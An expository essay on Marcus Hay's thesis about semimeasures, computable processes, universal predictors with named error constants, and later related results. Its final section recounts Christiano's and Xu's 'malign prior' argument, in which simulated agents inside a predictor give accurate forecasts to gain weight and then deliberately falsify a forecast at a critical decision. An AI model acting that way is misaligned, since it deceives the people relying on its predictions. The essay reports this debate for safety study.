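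In December 2025 Cole Wyeth, a student of Ming Li, returned to the question with Hutter. Their paper, *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, replaces AIXI's reward total with any continuous utility function over histories, so they have to decide what a history that stops is worth. Their Theorem 7 gives every semimeasure a unique probability distribution over finite and infinite sequences. In that distribution, the probability of a finite string is the semimeasure's value on the string minus the sum of its values on the string's one-symbol extensions. Hay had already proved this as Theorem 2.12 of his thesis. Wyeth and Hutter do not cite the thesis, and write that they know of no published formal theory beyond suggestions in a 2024 textbook. They also define expected utilities for semimeasures, which Hay did not attempt.

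They also doubt that the missing probability has much to do with death, since a hypothesis may just fail to produce a further prediction. They propose instead that the missing probability represents ignorance and could belong to any continuation. In the two-coin example, the probability that the next symbol is 0 would then lie somewhere between 1/2 and 3/4. The agent values each plan by the least favourable way of sharing out the missing probability.

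The two readings can lead to opposite actions. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 gives a reward of 1 and action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes action 2, there is a probability of 1/2 that no further input arrives. The reward in round t is weighted by 2^-t, so always taking action 1 is worth 1. If the missing probability is death, always taking action 2 is worth 2/3, so the agent should take action 1. If it is ignorance, even the worst continuation gives 1 per round, because that is the lowest possible reward. Always taking action 2 is then worth 4/3, so the agent should take action 2.

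When 0 is a possible reward and none is negative, the worst continuation has zero reward and the readings give the same result. An advantage of the ignorance reading is that subtracting 1 from every reward lowers the value of every plan equally, so the change cannot make an agent suicidal. Wyeth and Hutter concede a weakness in this reading, which is that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst.

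### Programs that read random bits

Theorem 2.12 covers all semimeasures, including ones that no program could approximate. To bring in computability, Hay describes machines that read bits and print symbols as they run. One of them reads its input two bits at a time. It prints + for 00, prints − for 11, does nothing for 10 and halts for 01, so given 0011 it prints +−.

Hay defines a process as a function from bit sequences to symbol sequences that meets three conditions. Further input never removes a symbol from the output, every output symbol appears after finitely many input bits, and the function is computable in the sense that programs can produce two lists. The first list contains all pairs of an input p and a string x such that the output on p begins with x. The second gives the complete output for every input p whose output could grow with further bits. It leaves out other inputs because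 confirming that their output is complete can be impossible. For example, a machine might run some program and print + if the program halts. Anyone who could always confirm when this machine's complete output is empty could solve the halting problem. Hay shows that processes are exactly the functions that ordinary programs can compute if they have one extra instruction for reading a bit and another for printing a symbol.

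Any process becomes a source of predictions when its input comes from coin flips, as Solomonoff's universal machine does. The probability that the output begins with x is again the total weight of the inputs just long enough to produce x. For the two-bit machine, the inputs just long enough to print + as the first symbol are 00, 1000, 101000 and so on, and their weights add up to 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3. The first symbol is − with the same probability, and with probability 1/3 the machine halts before printing anything.

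### Building a process from lower bounds

Hay describes approximation from below as making a list. For an enumerable semimeasure ν, a program can list every true statement of the form "ν(x) is greater than α", where α is a rational number. The Dagstuhl abstract had "at least" instead of "greater than", and Hay explains in the thesis why this fails. His counterexample is a process that reads an n-bit program, then reads bits until it reaches a 1, and runs the program for one step per 0 read. If the program is still running after those steps, the process prints the program's text. The probability of that text is exactly 2^-n if the program never halts, and lower if it does. A list of true "at least 2^-n" statements would identify the programs that never halt, which is impossible. With "greater than", the list contains only bounds below 2^-n, and none of them proves that the program never halts.

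Theorem 3.29 equates enumerable semimeasures with the outputs of processes fed random bits. Proving that every such process gives an enumerable semimeasure is straightforward, because the method for approximating M(x) from below works for any process. Constructing a process from a given semimeasure takes Hay about thirty pages.

The construction works through the list of lower bounds. Whenever the process built so far gives a string less probability than the latest bound, Hay assigns unused inputs to that string until the two are equal. Suppose that ν(+) = 1/2 and ν(−) = 1/4, and that nothing follows the first symbol. The list might begin like this:

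| Bound | Probability still needed | Assignment |
|---|---|---|
| ν(+) > 1/4 | 1/4 | 00 prints + |
| ν(−) > 1/8 | 1/8 | 100 prints − |
| ν(+) > 3/8 | 1/8 | 010 prints + |
| ν(−) > 3/16 | 1/16 | 1010 prints − |

If the assignments continue in this pattern, the finished process prints + on all inputs that begin with 0 and − on all those that begin with 10, except for single infinite sequences of probability zero. It prints nothing on inputs that begin with 11. If it returned to the start after printing each symbol, it would become the two-coin example, with + for 0 and − for 1. Someone watching the construction can never be sure that 11 will stay unused, because a higher bound might still turn up later.

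Longer strings need more care because raising the probability of a string can also raise that of its beginnings. In one of Hay's examples, input 00 prints ∆, input 01 prints ∆Ξ, and inputs beginning with 1 print nothing. The next bound requires a probability of 1/4 for ∆∆Ξ. Assigning input 10 to it would also raise the probability of ∆ from 1/2 to 3/4, which may be more than ν allows, and the process could never undo the increase. Hay instead extends the output of input 00 from ∆ to ∆∆Ξ, which leaves the probability of ∆ at 1/2. The rule is to use the inputs that have already printed the most of the required string. If an input has too much weight, Hay splits it. For example, to get 3/8 from input 1, he assigns 100, 101 and 110 and keeps 111 free.

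There are always enough unused inputs. The process gives no string more probability than ν does, so strings that branch off from the required one have received no more than their share. The inputs that have printed only part of the required string therefore still have enough probability to cover the shortfall. As a result, the process meets every bound in turn, and its probabilities rise to those of ν.

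The theorem is much older than the thesis. *Randomness and Semi-measures* (Bienvenu, Hölzl and colleagues, 2013) credits it to a 1970 paper by Levin and Alexander Zvonkin. Sterkenburg describes Levin's proof as an outline and cites Day for a detailed construction. Hay claims only that his proof is new.

### Knowledge and ignorance

One way to read the theorem is that every enumerable forecast amounts to a simulation with some randomness. Hay gives the example of forecasting which floors an elevator will visit in a five-floor building. A program can simulate the elevator and the people who call it, using random bits to decide who arrives and when.

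In a footnote Hay credits a second reading to a personal communication from Yudkowsky. In this reading, a semimeasure represents partial knowledge of a sequence, and the construction splits this into a fully known process and an input about which nothing is known except that it never ends. In the example with + and −, the forecaster's knowledge that + is twice as likely as − becomes a fact about the process, which sets aside twice as much input for +.

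Hay gives a separate argument that fair coin flips represent complete ignorance. If we know nothing about a sequence, we still know nothing about it after learning that its second bit has been inverted, so 001010 and 011010 must have the same probability. The same reasoning applies to every other bit, so each string of length n has probability 2^-n.

The case for using fair coins has to rest mostly on that argument, because the theorem does not single them out. Sterkenburg proves that any computable source of random bits works if it gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability. For example, if a coin lands 1 three times out of four, a process can read its flips in pairs, ignore 00 and 11, and treat 01 as a fair 0 and 10 as a fair 1. Adding this step to the front of the process for + and − leaves its output probabilities unchanged, although a person who knows the coin's bias is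 not completely ignorant of the input. The process is not unique even with fair flips, since exchanging the roles of 0 and 1 in the input gives another that fits equally well.

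## 2007 to 2026: universal predictors, their error bounds and later tests of them

Many processes can give the same predictions, so in the last chapter of the thesis Hay compares the processes themselves. He counts the extra input bits one process needs to imitate another.

### The price of imitation

One of Hay's examples uses two small processes, M and U. M prints ∆ at once and then reads a single bit. If the bit is 1, M adds Ξ, and if it is 0, M prints nothing more. U reads a bit before it prints anything. If the bit is 0, U prints ∆Ξ. If it is 1, U prints ∆ and reads a second bit. If the second bit is 0, the output ends there. If it is 1, U reads a third bit, ignores its value and adds Ξ. Replacing the first bit of M's input with 10 if it is 0, or with 110 if it is 1, makes U print exactly what M prints. The new input is at most two bits longer.

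Hay calls this kind of recoding a simulation. It must turn different inputs into different inputs, and if one input is the beginning of another, the same must hold after the recoding. In a strong simulation, U prints exactly what M prints at every stage, while in a weak one U may print further symbols after M's. The simulation complexity of M relative to U, written S_U(M), is the smallest k for which some simulation never lengthens an input by more than k bits. In the example, the strong complexity is 2 and the weak complexity is 1, because putting a 0 in front of any input makes U print ∆Ξ, and both of M's possible outputs are beginnings of ∆Ξ.

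Theorem 4.8 turns the cost of imitation into a limit on error. For every string x,

error of U on x ≤ error of M on x + S_U(M).

In the proof, the probability M gives to x is the total weight of the inputs that make M print x. Recoding adds at most k bits to each input, so it divides the total weight by at most 2^k. U prints x on all the recoded inputs, so it gives x at least 2^-k times the probability that M does. If M gives x a probability of 1/8 and k is 5, U gives it at least 1/256, so an error of 3 bits becomes at most 8 bits. In an appendix, Hay proves the same inequality for sets of infinite inputs.

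Hay's last step is to build a process, U, that can imitate every other. He numbers all the processes. U counts the 0s before the first 1 in its input, then runs the process with that number on the rest. Given 0001 followed by q, for example, U runs process 3 on q. Imitating process i therefore takes at most i + 1 extra bits of input, and U's predictions dominate every enumerable semimeasure.

This code is wasteful because it uses 1,000,001 bits for process 1,000,000. Writing the number in binary, after a run of 0s that shows how many digits to expect, takes 39 bits. Either code gives a universal process, because the construction requires only that no code word is the beginning of another.

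### Bounds with named constants

Two limits on the error of a universal predictor follow:

error of U on x ≤ error of ν on x + S_U(ν), for any enumerable semimeasure ν

error of U on x ≤ S_U(x)

S_U(ν) is the complexity of the simplest process that generates ν, and S_U(x) is the number of bits U needs to imitate a process that prints x whatever its input. In the weak form, S_U(x) is the length of the shortest input that makes U print x. Suppose starting its input with a certain 300 bits makes U behave like some weather forecaster. Then, whatever the weather, U's total error over 10,000 days exceeds the forecaster's by at most 300 bits, or 0.03 bits a day on average.

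Results in this field usually hold "up to a constant" that nobody specifies. That is enough for statements about infinite sequences, but a bound with an unknown constant gives no information about the next 10,000 days. Hay labels every constant. These constants are complexities, which no general method can compute, but anyone who finds a way for U to imitate a rival has an upper limit on U's disadvantage. Each label also includes U, which shows that the constant depends on the choice of U.

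Defining complexity by recoding can give much tighter bounds than counting the bits of a program. Hay describes a process that prints a string z, reads n bits and ignores them, then adds another symbol if the next bit is 0. It prints exactly z half the time, so its error on z as a complete sequence is 1 bit. Recoding also gives 1 bit, since it only has to insert a 1 after the first n bits. But an initial string of input bits that guarantees the output z must be at least n + 1 bits long, so for n = 1,000, a bound based on its length would be 1,001 bits.

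### Sequences that end

The textbooks that Hay draws on define dominance by the probabilities that a sequence begins with a given string. Hay calls this weak dominance. Strong dominance, which he presents as new, also limits the error on complete finite sequences.

A predictor that always guesses a first symbol shows the difference. It prints 0 or 1 at random, then runs a universal process that prints bits. If the first bit of that process matches the guess, the rest of its output follows. Otherwise nothing more appears. Every string of two or more bits keeps half the probability it had under the universal process, which adds one bit of error, so the new predictor still weakly dominates every enumerable semimeasure. However, it gives the empty sequence a probability of zero. If no symbol ever arrives, another predictor that gave the empty sequence a probability of 1/4 has an error of 2 bits,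 while the new predictor's error is infinite.

The same trick works after any string, so a weakly universal predictor can rule out an ending at any chosen point. Hay notes that the standard constructions are strongly universal and don't have this fault.

### Universal predictors without universal processes

Hay had shown that every universal process gives a universal semimeasure, but he left the converse open. In *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) proved that some dominant semimeasures come from no universal machine. They do not cite the thesis, but their counterexample is Hay's first-symbol guesser. Their universal machines can run any program until it has printed n symbols and then stop, so they always give some probability to stopping. The guesser cannot come from such a machine because it gives no probability to stopping before the first symbol.

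This does not settle Hay's question by itself, because his class of universal processes is wider than that of Wood and colleagues. They require a fixed code word for each machine, followed by that machine's own input, and allow no other input to produce output. Hay accepts any recoding that adds a limited number of bits.

The guesser fails Hay's wider test too. A process N can be built that reads its input in blocks of 2, 3, 4 and more bits. After the first all-0 block, it reads one more bit, prints it and stops. N has about a 58% chance of staying silent forever, but until it prints, either symbol is still possible. If a process V can imitate N, even weakly, with k extra bits, V must be silent on the recoded input while N is silent, because V cannot take back a symbol and may still have to print the other one. V therefore has at least a 0.58 × 2^-k chance of staying silent forever. A universal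 process must be able to imitate N, and the guesser is never silent, so no universal process generates the guesser's predictions.

The answer to Hay's question is therefore no for weak universality. The example does not settle the question for strong universality, because its guesser is not strongly universal.

Wood and colleagues also proved that, apart from the value for the empty string, the semimeasures of their universal machines are exactly the universal mixtures, which are weighted averages of all enumerable semimeasures. They asked whether this smaller class has any advantage in prediction, since dominance alone is enough to prove that a predictor learns.

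### Low error without convergence

Solomonoff proved in 1978 that if a computable source generates the data, a universal predictor's probabilities converge to the true ones with probability 1. The theorem allows exceptions among individual sequences, even random ones. A sequence is random in this sense if it passes every effective test of randomness for its source, such as having the right long-run frequencies. In *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, Hutter and Muchnik (2006) constructed a universal semimeasure and a random sequence on which its probabilities do not converge to the true ones.

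This is compatible with Hay's bounds, which limit total error. Suppose the source is a fair coin. Compared with the true probability of 0.5, a predictor gains 0.26 bits if it gave the bit that occurs a probability of 0.6, and loses 0.32 bits if it gave that bit 0.4. These gains and losses can continue forever and roughly cancel, so the total stays within the limit although the individual probabilities never converge.

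Hutter and Muchnik left open whether a better-chosen universal semimeasure would converge on every random sequence. In 2015 Tor Lattimore and Hutter proved that no universal mixture does so if the probabilities of both possible next bits must converge, including that of the bit that does not occur. Their result also covers the predictors that Solomonoff's construction produces, because Wood and colleagues proved these equivalent to universal mixtures.

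Saarinen (2025), in *Limits of Solomonoff Induction*, extended both of these failures from fair coin flips to any computable source that always gives each possible next bit a probability above some fixed minimum. The predictor fails on a sequence whose next bit is 0 whenever the predictor gives the resulting string no more probability than the source does, and 1 otherwise. In the proof for universal mixtures, the predictor's probabilities for 0 and 1 infinitely often add up to less than 1 by at least a fixed amount. On Hay's reading, this missing probability means that the predictor keeps allowing for the sequence to end, although it never does.

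Saarinen thinks the results further weaken the case for treating Solomonoff's method as a gold standard, but he concedes that such a sequence looks as if an adversary had designed it. He suggests also judging methods by their performance on practical tasks. The failures do little to weaken the case for using the method, because for any given source the sequences on which it fails have a total probability of zero.

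### A film inside a universe

The limit on error is low only if U can produce the sequence from a short input. Hay argues that this may be true of the sequences people meet, and tests the idea on a film. An uncompressed film of 100 minutes takes about 10^12 bits at 640 by 480 pixels, 24 bits per pixel and 24 frames a second.

| Description of the film | Length in bits | Limit on average error per bit |
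|---|---|---|
| Every bit, plus a short copying program | just over 10^12 | about 1 |
| Lossless compression to half the size | 5 × 10^11 | 0.5 |
| Simulated universe, searched for a file with the same first 10^9 bits | 10^9, plus the program | 0.001, if the program is short |

The copying program's guarantee is worthless because coin flips already achieve an error of 1 bit per bit. The last method relies on the unlimited computing time that the theory allows. A program simulates the universe from its beginning using the laws of physics, looks for long strings of bits stored in matter, and prints the first one that matches. Hay also considers identifying the film by the place and time of a computer that holds it, or as the nth film in human history. He admits that the lengths of such programs are hard to estimate.

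Coordinates that pick out one of 10^80 atoms at one of 10^60 moments take only about 465 bits. But the program must also specify how the computer stores the film and, if physics involves chance, the chance events that led to this film and not another. Hay points out that a whole can be simple even when its parts are complex, as the set of all whole numbers is. A short program for the universe is therefore plausible, but the difficulty then lies in locating the film within it. The argument shows that ordinary compression may greatly overstate the film's complexity, but it doesn't give a figure for that complexity.

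The figure would also depend on U. Suppose a process prints this film whenever its input starts with 0, and otherwise passes the rest of its input to an ordinary universal process. This process is also universal, and it needs only one bit of input to print the film. Hay therefore limits his claim to "sufficiently nice" universal processes, such as those based on common programming languages, but does not define "nice". According to *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), the choice of machine has long been an open question and "no answer is in sight". Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, records the usual reply that the choice matters less as data accumulate, but Hay's named constants are supposed to be informative about short sequences too.

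### Agents inside the programs

If a short program can simulate a universe with film-makers, it can also simulate one whose inhabitants want to influence someone else's predictions. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raised this possibility in 2016, and Mark Xu expanded the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020).

Suppose people use a universal predictor to forecast a camera's readings and make important decisions based on the forecasts. One program that fits the readings simulates their universe and locates the camera. Another simulates a different universe with simple laws, where a civilization has worked out that a short program can simulate its world and that this program therefore carries weight in such predictors. The civilization guesses which parts of its world the program prints and writes the expected camera readings there. The program keeps its weight while these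 readings are correct, but before an important decision the civilization writes false ones.

The programs' starting weights depend on their lengths. The honest program has to specify one camera's location in its universe. The civilization looks for important decisions itself, so its program doesn't have to specify the camera. If the honest program took 500 bits and the civilization's took 480, the civilization's would start with about a million times the weight.

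Christiano restated the argument in the comments on a critical reply, *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*. The critic had objected that the inhabitants cannot discover which parts of their world the program prints, because the printing rules have no effect they can observe. In one small machine with 80 printing instructions and three options for each, they would face 3^80 possibilities, and picking one at random would take about 127 bits. Christiano answered that they could write the same message in many places at once, for example in high-energy experiments or in clumps of matter the size of stars. He thought a simple rule was more likely to read from one of those places than from an arbitrary camera on Earth. Neither of them measured the relevant program lengths, so the disagreement remains a matter of judgement.

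Hay's second bound offers another reply. If the honest program has 500 bits, the predictor can make at most 500 wrong guesses about the camera's bits, however many manipulators there are. A program that makes a false forecast also loses some or all of its weight. But the bound does not determine when the errors occur, and a few could do great harm at critical moments. In the comments on Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025), readers argued over this point, and one objected that a hypothesis with goals could wait for any length of time before making a false prediction.

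Wyeth had rejected Christiano's argument because he thought a predictor that reasons correctly should not be open to such attacks. He later took it more seriously because Solomonoff's predictor does not assume that it is running on a computer inside the world. It must use bits to learn that its data come from a decision-maker's sensor rather than, say, the inside of a star. But he still listed many obstacles. The simple universe would have to produce intelligent life fairly early, and its inhabitants would need a lot of computing power and a strong interest in influencing other universes. He guessed that the predictor "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

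A predictor that people could run would need a limit on each program's running time. One commenter on Wyeth's post observed that such a limit would usually exclude our own universe as a hypothesis, because simulating it takes so much computation. The limit would also exclude universes with manipulators in them if they took as much computation to simulate, along with the simulation that might have given Hay's film a short description. The commenter still worried that the search might instead select a faster program that learns for itself and has its own goals.
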